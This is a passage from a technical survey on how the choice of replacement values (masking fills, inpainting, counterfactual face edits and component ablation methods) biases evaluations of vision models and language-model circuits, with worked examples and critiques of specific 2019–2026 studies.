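| Retraining on masked inputs | 0.027 | 0.006 |
| MCal | 0.009 | 0.00002 |

The third row is evidence against token dropping. On the X-rays, a vision transformer modified to ignore missing squares, following Jain and colleagues, was almost as biased as the original. On the patient records, using the software's built-in method for handling missing values doubled the bias.

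MCal's advantage over retraining depended largely on using a separate correction for each masking rate, while a single retrained model had to handle all of them. When MCal used one correction for all rates, Sridhar and colleagues found that it usually did worse than retraining.

### Average skew and individual errors

The bias measure compares only totals. Suppose 50 of 100 scans show a tumor, and a model finds all 50 when the scans are complete. If it also predicts 50 tumors on the masked scans but is right about only 25, its measured bias is still zero.

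The measure can penalize sensible behavior. If 40% of scans show a tumor and an evaluator hides the whole of every scan, a model does best by always answering "healthy". It is then right 60% of the time, but its measured bias is $\ln(1/0.6) \approx 0.51$. A model that answered "tumor" for a random 40% of scans would have no measured bias but be right only 52% of the time. The model that always answers "healthy" would do better on Madsen and colleagues' check for fully masked texts.

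MCal corrects some individual errors because it learns from pairs of complete and masked inputs, not from the totals. If masking lowers the tumor score by three points in every scan, adding three points back corrects every prediction. But MCal uses only the scores, so its output is the same for a masked scan with a visible tumor and a masked healthy scan if their scores are the same. Whether it helps with a particular image therefore depends on whether the network's scores still reflect what is visible.

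Sridhar and colleagues report that accuracy on masked inputs was comparable or better after correction at every masking rate on the three datasets they plot. This suggests that the correction does not just redistribute errors, although accuracy is still an average over inputs. They also found that LIME's explanations of brain scans improved, in that the top-ranked squares alone preserved more of the model's confidence. Some of that improvement is expected because the correction is fitted to restore the original prediction when parts are missing.

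An auditor can apply MCal to a finished system if its owner reveals the class scores. The explanation then describes the system and the correction together. For a masked scan, the corrected output uses other scans with similar scores to estimate what the system would have predicted from the complete scan.

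## Realistic replacements in images

MCal corrects a model's outputs and leaves the damaged pictures as they are. Other evaluators instead try to make a photograph with an object removed look like an ordinary photograph of a scene that never contained the object, because training should have prepared the model for such a photograph. This approach also suits tests of commercial models, since outsiders can't retrain them or make them drop tokens.

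### From grey squares to inpainting

The simplest replacement value, or fill, is a constant color such as black or grey. It hides everything it covers, but photographs rarely contain flat squares with sharp edges, and in Jain and colleagues' experiment such squares led a classifier to predict "crossword puzzle". Random noise has no flat areas, but few photographs contain patches of static either. Blur replaces each pixel with an average of the pixels around it, which keeps the colors plausible and the edges soft but can leave the object recognizable.

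Generative inpainting is meant to hide the object and look natural. An inpainting model is trained on photographs with missing regions and learns to fill them with content that fits the rest of the picture. Many current inpainters are diffusion models, which start with noise in the hole and remove it in small steps, guided by the visible surroundings. Others are generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces pictures while a second learns to distinguish them from real ones, and the first trains until the second can no longer do so. Neither kind can recover what was behind the object. Both fill the hole with whatever usually appeared in such surroundings in their training data, so an object on a kitchen counter might be replaced with more counter or with a toaster.

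An ideal inpainter would sample the missing pixels from their distribution given the visible ones, which is how the conditional version of Shapley values replaces missing features. A constant fill does not depend on the visible pixels, much as the interventional version replaces missing features without using the known ones. The choice between a grey square and an inpainted patch therefore raises some of the same issues as the earlier dispute over these two versions.

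### How the fill changes the ranking

Picard and colleagues compared 11 fills that don't use a generative model, including constant colors, two kinds of noise, the picture's average color, shuffled pixels, and versions of the picture with scrambled spatial frequencies. The deletion test ranked attribution methods very differently depending on the fill.

The insertion test, which starts with a completely filled picture and restores the top-ranked pixels first, gave much more stable rankings for the same ResNet-50 classifier. But about 80% of the insertion score came from pictures far from the training data, while about 80% of the deletion score came from fairly ordinary pictures. Picard and colleagues think that insertion rewards whichever method brings the picture back near the training data in the fewest steps, so its rankings may agree because they share a bias. The model may also classify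 a partly restored picture correctly through internal steps that it doesn't use on the complete one. Other researchers had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score to get a more stable measure, but its ranking of 12 methods still changed with the fill.

This instability doesn't require a complicated network. Take a linear model, $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$, in which each pixel has a brightness $x_i$ between 0 and 1 and a weight $w_i$. Replacing pixel $i$ with a constant $c$ lowers the output by

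$$w_i(x_i - c)$$

The deletion test favors methods that make the output fall quickly, so the best ranking starts with the pixel whose deletion lowers the output most. Suppose two pixels have weights 2 and 1 and brightnesses 0.6 and 1.

| Fill | Drop from pixel 1 | Drop from pixel 2 | Best pixel to remove first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black ($c = 0$) | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Mid-grey ($c = 0.5$) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2 |
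| Added noise averaging 0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 | 2 |

Picard and colleagues prove two propositions of this kind. With a black fill, the best ranking orders pixels by $w_i x_i$. On a linear model, four attribution methods produce that order: the gradient multiplied by the pixel value, Integrated Gradients, occlusion (which blacks out one part at a time) and RISE (which averages the model's output over many random masks). When random noise between 0 and 1 is added to the pixels instead, the best ranking depends only on the weights, which the plain gradient and SmoothGrad measure.

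Picard and colleagues get the direction wrong when they conclude that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are the best methods under added noise. The noise averages 0.5, so adding it to a pixel with a positive weight raises the output. The deletion score is therefore lowest when noise is added to the pixels with the smallest weights first, and the gradient's order is the worst possible. Their broader conclusion still holds, because the best order depends on the fill.

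### Removing information without making the picture strange

According to Picard and colleagues, a good fill should remove information and keep the picture close to the model's training data. They measured removal by how far the model's raw class scores fell. They measured closeness by comparing the model's internal features for the edited picture with those for the most similar training example. Among the 11 fills they tested, those that removed more information also moved the picture further from the training data, and none did well on both measures.

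When the researchers gave the classifier images containing only a fill, it assigned several of them to a class with high confidence, so those fills did not work as blank inputs.

They therefore designed a fill for each model. An optimization procedure searches for a picture that makes all the inputs to the network's final layer zero, while keeping the strength of each spatial frequency at the average for real photographs. The resulting patterns vary greatly between models. This fill gave a better compromise than the other 11, partly because its design favors it on the researchers' measure of removal. They used class scores, which consist only of fixed constants when the final layer's inputs are all zero. The search is also not guaranteed to find the best picture.

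### When the inpainter puts the evidence back

Picard and colleagues left inpainting out of their measurements, but they argue with examples against using it to escape this compromise. In one, a classifier recognizes a husky by the snow behind it. A correct attribution method ranks the snow highest, so the deletion test removes the snow first. Given the dog and the remaining snow, the inpainter fills the hole with more snow. The classifier's prediction doesn't change, so the correct explanation gets a bad score. If the test removes the dog instead, the inpainter replaces it with snow, which adds to the evidence the classifier uses.

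The same failure is clearest in the data where $x_1$ always equals $x_2$. Suppose both are 1 and an evaluator deletes $x_1$, the only feature that model A uses. A perfect inpainter would infer the missing 1 from $x_2$ and restore it. Model A's output would stay at 1, so $x_1$ would appear not to matter. Replacing $x_1$ with 0 would lower the output to 0, correctly showing that $x_1$ matters, but it requires the impossible input $(0,1)$.

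In another of their examples, one attribution method selects pixels scattered at random and another selects connected areas. The inpainter reconstructs pictures with the same content from both, so the two methods would get the same deletion score. The test then depends more on how well the inpainter can guess than on which pixels the classifier uses.

These are strong arguments against using inpainting to score heatmaps, though without measurements they don't show how often the problem occurs. They matter less when the evaluator wants to know how a model would respond if an object had never been in the scene. The snow would still have been there without the dog, so restoring it is correct. Wen and colleagues limited their edits to such cases. They never removed backgrounds such as sky or ground, and they discarded any object that covered more than 30% of the picture.

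### Plausible fills that change the caption

An inpainter may add new evidence even when it isn't restoring evidence that was removed. In *How Do Inpainting Artifacts Propagate to Language?*, Yashwante, Abrahamyan and colleagues (2026) hid the center of each picture, reconstructed it with one of three versions of the inpainter Stable Diffusion, and compared a model's captions for the original and the reconstruction. They weren't trying to remove anything, so ideally the two captions would have been the same.

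Some captions changed a lot. "A man in a blue shirt" became "a woman in a blue shirt", and a blue and white plane became "a blue truck with a tail". A tennis player's blue shorts turned black. The reconstructions looked coherent, so someone who hadn't seen the originals might not suspect an error.

The captioning model may have described these new pictures correctly, since "woman" is the right word if the inpainter drew a woman's face. But an evaluator who wanted to know how the hidden area affected the caption would be measuring the effect of replacing the original content with the inpainter's guess, not the effect of removing that content.

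On ordinary photographs, the closer a reconstruction was to the original image, the closer its caption was to the original caption. Pixel differences and a learned measure of visual similarity predicted caption similarity best, while a common measure of structural similarity was much less reliable. Each correlation uses only about nine points per dataset, one for each combination of an inpainter and a method of damaging the center of the image. Some of these methods left more of the original intact, which would improve both the reconstruction and the caption. On chest X-rays and spectrograms, caption scores barely changed even when the reconstructions were poor, because the captions hardly varied.

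### Repeating the test with another inpainter

An evaluator can check whether a result depends on one inpainter's guesses by repeating the experiment with a different inpainter. Wen and colleagues did this for their study of scene descriptions. They had made 1,306 edited pictures by removing three to six objects, one at a time, from each of 307 photographs. Human participants and 19 vision-language models, which take pictures as input and answer in text, described what was happening in each picture. The researchers converted the descriptions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then ranked the objects by how much removing each one changed that meaning.

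Two groups of people agreed on the most important object in 73% of scenes, while the models agreed with people in 57 to 65%. The models' descriptions depended more than people's did on large, central or high-contrast objects, and less on whether the removed object was a person.

Wen and colleagues made the original edits with Nano Banana 2, which they describe as a diffusion model. They then remade all 1,306 edits with MAT, a GAN-based inpainter that sometimes leaves visible flaws, and tested all 19 models on the new pictures. The gap between models and people remained, and so did all four differences in what they depended on. This is good evidence that the findings don't come from a peculiarity of Nano Banana 2. The evidence would be stronger if people had also described the MAT pictures, but Wen and colleagues don't mention collecting new descriptions.

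They also checked whether the editor had changed anything outside the removed object. Such changes correlated only weakly with the object's size (−0.17, using a score where higher means a closer match). The changes were related to the shift in descriptions about as strongly for people as for the models, except for one small model, where the relation was weaker.

That check doesn't cover the area inside the hole. Removing a larger object leaves a larger patch of generated pixels with any inpainter. If the models are more sensitive than people to the texture of generated pixels, the models would appear to give more weight to large objects, and changing the inpainter wouldn't reveal the mistake. Wen and colleagues state that neither the models nor the participants detected any artifacts, but report no test of this.

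### Photographs with an essential part missing

Other evaluators use edited photographs to test whether a model detects that part of an object is missing. For *MissingBench-Verified*, Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected 452 pairs of pictures, each with a real photograph and a copy that lacks a part the object needs, such as a bicycle's handlebar or a kettle's spout. They made 64% of the edits with Nano Banana 2 and the rest with a manual eraser. The model receives one picture at a time and answers whether the part is clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible.

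Three annotators answered the same question about all 904 pictures without knowing which ones were edited. They also rated signs of editing from 1 (none) to 5 (obvious). The researchers redid an edit if at least two annotators still saw the part, at least two rated the signs of editing 4 or higher, or at least two couldn't see the part in the original. They sent back 21 items at least once. In the final set, the mean rating was 2.8 for edited pictures and 1.4 for originals, so the annotators often noticed signs of editing.

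In October 2026 the researchers tested nine models.

| Model | Edited: correctly answered "not visible" | Originals: correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 70.1% | 97.1% |
| Qwen3.8 Omni Flash | 60.4% | 96.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 54.2% | 98.5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.0% | 94.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46.9% | 99.8% |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX | 46.2% | 97.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 45.1% | 96.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 42.7% | 99.1% |
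| MiMo v2.6 Pro | 39.6% | 96.2% |
| Human annotators | 97.6% | 100.0% |

All nine models missed the same 73 items. Their results on the original images show that they knew the names of the parts and could find them when present. The wording of the question doesn't seem to explain the errors either. When the researchers asked five of the models to list every visible part, without naming the missing one in the question, the models ranked in the same order.

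Poor editing is also an unlikely explanation. A visible smudge where the handlebar should be suggests that something was removed, which should make "not visible" easier to choose. Such signs may have helped the annotators, which makes the comparison with people less clear. The human scores are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the same annotators' answers to decide which edits to redo.

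The more likely cause is that the models associate bicycles with handlebars, just as an inpainter associates huskies with snowy backgrounds. Wen and colleagues found something similar when the editor removed a fishing rod from one scene. People stopped describing fishing equipment and described trash instead, while models often inferred the missing context or mentioned the rod as if it were still there.

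Luo and colleagues also gave the models a simulated report that an object detector had not found the part. When the models received it after their first answer, average accuracy rose from 50.6% to 66.1%, but 44 to 85% of the initial errors remained, depending on the model. The researchers used the report only on edited pictures, where it was true, so a model that believed every report would also have improved.

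Better editing could make these pictures look cleaner, but they would still be unusual, since hardly any photographs show a kettle without a spout. Being unusual doesn't matter if the model is meant to inspect equipment, because an inspector has to notice missing parts.

### Changing one attribute of a face

Audits for bias often require changing a person's appearance instead of removing an object. An auditor might add make-up to a face and check whether a classifier's answer changes. Such edits are difficult because image generators learn from photographs in which many attributes occur together.

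In an early example, *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019), Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues tested a smile classifier using a GAN that turns a list of 128 numbers, $z$, into a picture of a face, $G(z)$. To find which way to move $z$ to add make-up, they fitted a linear classifier that separated the lists for faces with heavy make-up from the lists for faces without it, and took the unit vector $d$ perpendicular to its boundary. The picture $G(z + \lambda d)$ has more make-up as $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1, and less as it falls from 0 to −1.

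Moving in the make-up direction often changed the hair as well, and sometimes added or removed a beard. Celebrities who wear heavy make-up in photographs also tend to have certain hairstyles, so the directions overlap. If $d_m$ is the direction for make-up and $d_h$ is the direction for hair, a step of size $\lambda$ towards make-up also moves the face towards different hair by

$$\lambda\,(d_m \cdot d_h)$$

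The dot product of the make-up and hair directions is zero only if they are perpendicular. If it is 0.4, for example, a full step towards make-up is also 0.4 of a step towards different hair.

Denton and colleagues found that the smile classifier responded to several attributes that should be irrelevant, although the mouths in each pair of images looked nearly the same to them. They noted that accompanying changes, such as different hair, could have caused this response. They suggested asking people which other attributes seemed different in each pair, but left a large study to future work. They also chose not to edit perceived gender, partly because doing so would have changed a set of correlated features, and recommended editing only observable characteristics.

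Some additional changes are appropriate. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020), Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma use a causal graph to decide which attributes should change together. Age affects hair color, so making a face younger should also remove its grey hair, but dyeing the hair grey shouldn't add wrinkles, because hair color doesn't affect age. Their method encodes the face, changes the chosen attribute and only those attributes it affects, and generates a new picture. They compare this picture with the same generator's reconstruction of the unedited face, which serves as a simple control edit.

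With these pictures, Dash and colleagues found that a classifier trained to predict attractiveness was biased with respect to skin and hair color but not necklaces. The method depends on a graph that the auditor has to supply, and the right graph depends on the auditor's question. An auditor who wants to know whether a hiring tool treats older applicants worse should let the hair turn grey, while one who wants to know whether it reacts to wrinkles should keep the hair the same.

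### Checking the edited faces

Recent datasets deal with unwanted changes by generating many edits and throwing out the bad ones. Ramesh, Hooda and colleagues (2026), in *Counterface*, used three requirements. An edit is valid if it introduces no unnatural distortions and the face still belongs to the same person. It is correct if the target attribute really changed. It is specific if nothing else did. If $a_j(x)$ is 1 when face $x$ has attribute $j$ and 0 otherwise, then a specific edit of attribute $i$ that turns $x$ into $x'$ satisfies

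$$a_j(x') = a_j(x) \quad \text{for all } j \neq i$$

In practice they allowed some closely related attributes to change too.

They generated 144,000 candidate pairs covering 20 attributes and eight demographic groups. Automated detectors checked for distortions, and commercial vision-language models answered yes-or-no questions about each attribute. Of the 26,733 pairs that passed the checks for distortions and correctness, 11,821 also passed the check for specificity. On average, 86% of candidates with added or removed glasses passed all the checks, compared with 38% for heavy make-up.

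The researchers then surveyed people about a sample of pairs. They report that up to 84% of the accepted pairs met the requirements, counting any pair where at least one annotator agreed with the detectors. By majority vote, the figure was 63%. The annotators agreed that the person was the same in 95% of all surveyed pairs.

CounterFace tests face recognition systems, which determine whether two pictures show the same person. The researchers repeated the test on a larger set of pairs without the check for specificity. Error rates rose for most combinations of attribute and group, with large increases for facial hair and items that cover the face. This suggests that unwanted changes can make a recognition system appear more sensitive to an attribute than it is. However, pairs that pass a strict check may also have weaker edits overall, which would reduce errors too.

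Some of the remaining errors may be artifacts. Amazon's system failed to match 56% of the pairs in which the edit added or removed a thick beard on an East Asian woman, but it matched every such pair for Black men. An editor trained on few photographs of bearded women might also make the jaw or brow more masculine when it adds a beard. The specificity check would miss this because none of the 20 attributes describes the shape of the jaw or brow. Ramesh and colleagues avoided using a face recognition system to check identity because that would have favored pairs that such systems already match.

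In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2024) used people instead of automated detectors to check their edits. They changed the apparent sex of people in real photographs from two collections, CelebA and LFW, and asked five annotators to judge each pair of original and edited images. The annotators checked features such as facial hair, jawline and brow ridge. Only 230 of 720 pairs from CelebA and 144 of 632 from LFW received the three votes needed to be kept.

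Five other annotators then checked the remaining pairs. By majority vote, they judged that the apparent sex had changed correctly in 97% of the CelebA pairs and 99% of the LFW pairs. Blond hair, grey hair and smiling had stayed the same in an average of 96% of the CelebA pairs and 94% of the LFW pairs.

After the edit, an ordinary classifier for blond hair changed its answer on 10.3% of the CelebA pairs, and one for smiling changed its answer on 18.1% of the LFW pairs. If the editor altered hair color in about 4% of pairs, the average rate for CelebA, then up to 4 of the 10.3 percentage points could be correct responses to different hair. By the same reasoning, up to about 6 of the 18.1 points for smiling could be correct responses to changed expressions. So both classifiers probably respond to apparent sex, but less often than the raw rates of 10.3% and 18.1%.

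Make-up is a harder problem because many of the women in both collections wear it, and the editor tended to remove it when making a woman's face look male. Jung and colleagues would have lost many pairs if they had rejected every such change, so they told the annotators to accept these changes. Their results therefore describe the combined effect of sex-related features and make-up.

The filtering also limits the results to faces that the editor handled well. More than two-thirds of the edited pairs failed, and a classifier may behave differently on the faces in those pairs.

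### Natural to people, unusual to a model

Human annotators can confirm that the target is gone and that the edited picture looks right to them. But the picture may still differ from unedited ones in ways that people miss and a model picks up.

Luo and colleagues looked for such patterns inside Qwen3-VL-8B, a model whose activations they could read. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input, to tell edited pictures from originals. Its score is the chance that it rates a random edited picture as more likely to be edited than a random original, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probe scored 0.87 at the model's first layer and between 0.89 and 0.94 at every later one. The model's own answers without reasoning scored 0.82. When it reasoned first, it reported the missing part in only 29% of edited pictures.

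The probe may be detecting the edit rather than the missing part, so its success doesn't establish that the model registers the missing part and then fails to mention it. Nano Banana 2 redraws the whole picture, often at a different resolution. Probes trained on a region far from the missing part worked as well as probes trained on the region where the part had been (0.734 against 0.727). This suggests that the edit leaves traces across the whole picture, although it isn't conclusive, since the model being probed mixes information between regions.

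Yashwante and colleagues found related differences in a vision transformer. Its overall representations of pictures with a reconstructed center formed a group clearly separate from those of the originals, even though the reconstructions often looked plausible. The model's attention, which determines how much each part of the picture contributes to the next layer, changed most inside the reconstructed area and in the later layers. Some of these differences could be a normal response to new content, such as a woman in place of a man.

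A model can also contain traces of an edit that don't affect its answer, and people can object to a smudge that makes no difference to the model. So neither a high probe score nor a poor human rating establishes that an edit has biased a result. MissingBench-Verified would allow a more direct check, because its data list the editor used for each item. One can compare the models' answers on pictures that Nano Banana 2 redrew with their answers on pictures that a person edited with the eraser. The comparison would need to allow for differences in difficulty between the two sets.

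## Replacement values for ablated components

People can't judge by eye whether an activation seems natural, as they can with an edited photograph. Critics of ablation therefore object that a fall in performance reflects both the component's importance and the damage done by the replacement value. Later layers lose information from the component, but they also receive a value they may never have processed in training.

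Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, divide the effect of ablating a component into deletion, which is the loss of the component's information, and spoofing, which is the rest. Spoofing can happen in two ways. The replacement value may belong to a different input, so the model processes the current input as if it were that one. Or the value may contradict the information from the remaining components, which produces combinations that never occurred in training. An evaluator who wants to know how much the model uses a component's information is trying to measure deletion, so spoofing is an artifact.

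Suppose a component's activation $a$ averages 5 across inputs and the model's output is $2a-10$. For an input with $a=6$, the output is 2. Replacing the activation with its average changes the output to 0, while replacing it with zero changes the output to −10. So mean ablation measures an effect of 2 and zero ablation an effect of 12. The extra 10 arises because the rest of the model subtracts 10 on every input to cancel the component's average contribution, and still subtracts it when that contribution is removed.

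### What each method deletes

Let $a(x)$ be the component's ordinary activation on input $x$, and let $f(x,a)$ be the model's output when the evaluator sets the component to $a$. The unedited output is $f(x)=f(x,a(x))$.

| Method | Output | Deletes | Keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $f(x,0)$ | Everything, including what is the same for all inputs | Nothing |
| Mean | $f(x,\mathbb{E}[a(X)])$ | Whatever varies between inputs | The average value |
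| Resample | $f(x,a(X'))$ | Any link to this input | What all inputs share, plus details of another input |
| Counterfactual | $f(x,a(\pi(x)))$ | Whatever differs between the prompt and its altered copy | Whatever the two share |
| Optimal | $f(x,a^*)$ | Any link to this input | A constant chosen to suit the later layers |

Here $X$ and $X'$ are random inputs from the task, drawn independently of $x$, and $\pi(x)$ is an altered copy of $x$, such as the sentence about John and Mary with two other names. Resample and counterfactual ablation are both forms of activation patching. The constant $a^*$ is the one that minimises the expected loss:

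$$a^*=\arg\min_a\;\mathbb{E}\big[L\big(f(X,a),\,f(X)\big)\big]$$

The loss $L$ measures how far the edited output is from the unedited one.

Suppose that $a$ in the earlier example is 4 for half the inputs and 6 for the other half, and that the loss is the squared difference in output. Zero ablation then has an average loss of 104, resample ablation 8, and mean ablation 4. Resampling has a higher loss than mean ablation because half the draws come from the other half of the inputs, which changes the output by 4. The best constant is the mean, 5, so optimal and mean ablation agree. They always agree when the output depends linearly on the component and the loss is the squared difference.

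In other cases, replacing a component's value with its mean can create a spurious effect. Suppose the value $a$ is always −1 or 1, with a mean of 0, and the output is $a^2$. The output is 1 for every input, but replacing $a$ with its mean, a value it never takes, changes every output to 0. Resampling correctly measures no effect, as does optimal ablation, which would set $a$ to −1 or 1.

### Optimal ablation

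Li and Janson think evaluators should measure a component's importance by how well the model could have done without it. If two replacement values both remove all information about the input but one gives a higher loss, the extra loss can't be due to the missing information.

Optimal ablation therefore has the smallest expected loss of any method whose replacement value doesn't depend on the input. Zero and the mean are constants, and $a^*$ is by definition the constant with the smallest expected loss. Resample ablation uses a random value, but its expected loss is an average of the losses for the constants it might draw, which can't be lower than the minimum. The guarantee doesn't cover counterfactual ablation, because the altered prompt depends on the original and can retain useful information about it.

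No formula gives $a^*$ for a real network. Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust the constant by gradient descent. This could miss the true minimum, but in practice it reduced the loss a great deal.

They compared the methods on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using sentences like the one about John and Mary, in which the model has to name the indirect object. They ablated each attention head and each MLP block, the part of a layer that processes each word position separately. The table shows how closely each method's ranking of the components matched the ranking from counterfactual ablation. It also shows the optimal loss as a share of each method's loss for the median component.

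| Method | Rank correlation with counterfactual | Optimal loss as a share of this method's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Resample | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Mean over altered prompts | 0.833 | 31.7% |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 100% |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 88.9% |

For a typical component, about 89% of the loss under zero ablation and two-thirds of the loss under mean ablation was avoidable without restoring any information about the particular sentence. This is strong evidence that the usual loss figures overstate how much the model depends on a component's information. The rank correlations are weaker evidence for optimal ablation, because they measure agreement with counterfactual ablation, and nobody knows the correct ranking for GPT-2.

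Li and Janson also tested circuits, which are small sets of components and connections that supposedly carry out a task. The usual test is to ablate everything outside the circuit. With 1,000 connections left intact, the best circuit they found under optimal ablation had a loss 32% lower than the best under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resample ablation. Unless the search failed, optimal ablation had to beat mean and resample ablation. The comparison with counterfactual ablation is more informative, because optimal ablation's constants contain no information about the particular sentence, while counterfactual values may contain some. The constants still gave a lower loss, so at least part of the counterfactual loss must be an artifact.

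The ablation method also affected how good a circuit found by hand appeared. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower than the manual circuit's. Under the other methods, automated searches found smaller circuits with losses 84 to 85% lower. Li and Janson count this in favor of optimal ablation, because the manual circuit came from a detailed study of the model and probably contains the important parts.

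Li and Janson also used optimal constants to find where a larger model, GPT-2 XL, retrieves facts. They hid the subject of a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", then restored a few layers' original activations and measured how much of the correct answer's probability came back. When they hid the subject with random noise, as in earlier work, the best group of attention layers restored 20.2%, and a range of apparently unimportant layers restored 7.0% on average. With optimal constants, the figures were 42.6% and 1.7%. The higher peak is partly a result of the method, because they chose the constants to make the restored answer as probable as possible. That can't explain the drop in the other layers, so the sharper contrast is some evidence that the noise was obscuring the difference between layers.

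### Circuit scores

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* examines how much the score of a fixed circuit depends on the details of the test. The score, called faithfulness, compares the logits (raw scores) of the right and wrong names. If $F$ is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated and $M$ is the full model, the score is

$$100\times\frac{F_{\text{right}}-F_{\text{wrong}}}{M_{\text{right}}-M_{\text{wrong}}}$$

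The researchers who found the indirect-object circuit reported a score of 87% after replacing the outputs of whole components with averages over sentences containing three unrelated names, except at the word positions where the circuit uses those components. Using activations from individual sentences of that kind instead of their average lowered the score, although the difference was not statistically significant for one version of the test. Averaging over more sentences raised the score.

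The score also depended on other details. Ablating individual connections instead of whole components raised it, in one version to a median well over 100%, and ablating at every word position lowered it. Averaging the two logit differences before dividing also gave a lower score than computing a percentage for each sentence and averaging the percentages. A few sentences had scores in the tens of thousands of percent, probably because the full model barely preferred the right name, so the denominator was close to zero. A researcher who had seen a score above 100% or below 0% might have trusted the circuit less or included different connections.

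The replacement value can determine which circuit is correct. Suppose a component outputs 5 for every input and the model's output is still $2a-10$. Mean, resample and optimal ablation all measure an effect of zero, while zero ablation lowers the output by 10. The first three results correctly show that the component doesn't distinguish one input from another. But an engineer who deleted it to save computation would break the model unless they added the 5 back as a constant.

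*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* shows that the correct circuit can depend on the replacement value, using a tiny network that was compiled from known rules rather than trained. The network calculates what fraction of the characters so far are the letter x. One connection supplies only the position of each character, which is the same for every text. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the correct circuit has to include the connection. Resampling replaces it with identical information, so the circuit can leave the connection out. Earlier researchers tested three automatic search methods, all based on resampling, against the circuit that zero ablation requires, and concluded that the methods missed part of it. All three could perfectly recover the circuit that resampling requires.

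The paper recommends choosing the ablation method based on what the circuit should explain. For the indirect-object task, that means using zero ablation if the circuit should include whatever makes the model produce a name at all, and mean ablation if it should explain only the choice between names. This makes sense for the compiled network, where zeroing a connection removes only what the program put there. In a trained network, zeroing a component also removes any constant that later layers have learned to cancel, so a large effect wouldn't show that the component helps make the model produce a name.

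### Repeating an ablation with a second value

Several studies from 2026 report results for more than one replacement value. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks from five models with up to 4 billion parameters. They set each circuit's activations to zero and measured how much accuracy fell on that task and on the others, then repeated the experiment with average activations instead of zeros. For circuits made of heads and MLP blocks, the drops in accuracy from the two methods correlated at 0.97. For circuits made of individual neurons, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on how they selected the neurons.

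Two replacement methods can agree that an effect exists but give quite different estimates of its size. In one comparison of zeros and averages, ablating a task's own heads and blocks reduced performance on that task only slightly more than ablating another task's, by 0.7 percentage points with zeros and 1.6 with averages. The difference was much larger for neurons, at 29.4 points with zeros and 36.1 with averages. In one Llama model, the difference for neurons was 19.9 points with zeros and 32.2 with averages.

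Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, found a similar pattern with circuits for judging the sentiment of Indonesian text. In a 3-billion-parameter model, replacing the circuit's heads with their averages reduced accuracy by 53.9%, compared with 4.3% for the same number of random heads outside the circuit. The gap was much smaller on Buginese, one of the languages to which they transferred the model, where the reductions were 9.4% and 5.6%. When they used zeros instead of averages, ablating the circuit still did the most damage on average. Keeping the circuit and ablating all the other heads gave more variable results with zeros.

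This difference between the two tests may explain why the circuit scores were so unstable while Li and Subramani's results were fairly stable. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the circuit contains about 52 of the 672 heads. Ablating the circuit replaces those 52, but keeping only the circuit replaces the other 620, so small artifacts from each one could add up to a large error.

Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, offer weaker evidence that the choice of replacement value matters little. They zeroed parts of language models' weights and compared the resulting errors with those of people whose language was impaired by brain damage. As a check on one model, they used the weights' overall average instead of zero. Both replacements moved the model's next-word probabilities almost equally far from normal, with a median difference of about 2%.

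But the average weight was only 0.2% as large as the weights it replaced, so the experiment compared zero with a value close to zero. Using the averages of individual rows and columns, which were larger, raised the median gap to about 17% and 55%. Those replacements were also worse at reproducing the differences in generated text between damage to attention and damage to MLP blocks. Roll and colleagues draw only a narrow conclusion from the check, and describe their lesions as a stress test rather than a measurement of what a component normally does.

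### Two heads in an astronomy model

In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) compared zeroing with patching for one attention head, and with mean ablation for another. The model uses a galaxy's brightness and image to estimate its redshift, which indicates its distance. They measured accuracy with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average redshift. The intact model scored 0.931.

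Of the twelve heads in the first layer, Head 1 contained the clearest information about how spread out a galaxy is. Setting its output to zero reduced $R^2$ by less than 0.001. The researchers also replaced the head's output on one galaxy with its output on another that had almost the same redshift but a very different spread. If the model relied on Head 1 for this information, its prediction for the first galaxy should have moved towards its prediction for the second. On average, it moved less than 1% of the way.

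The crude and careful edits give similar results here, but only for a head with almost no effect. The zeroing result would have been fairly convincing by itself, since Li and Janson's argument implies that the best constant would have reduced performance no more than zero did. Neither result means that the model ignores how spread out a galaxy is. Replacing the images with compact blobs of the same brightness reduced $R^2$ to 0.556, and the other eleven heads together contained about as much of this information as Head 1 alone.

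Head 3 mattered much more. Setting its output to zero reduced $R^2$ by 0.052, while replacing the output with its average reduced it by 0.099, so zero isn't always the more damaging replacement. The later layers must do something more complicated than add Head 3's contribution to the prediction, because otherwise the average should have been about the best constant to use.

Mean ablation of Head 3 had an even larger effect than zeroing, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that zeroing can't have exaggerated the head's importance. This doesn't follow, since both replacement values could do damage. Mean ablation lowered $R^2$ to 0.832, below the 0.869 of a version that received no images, so part of the fall may come from a misleading value. Replacing the head's output with the constant that maximises $R^2$ would lower the score by at most 0.052, and possibly much less.

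### What a well-chosen value can hide

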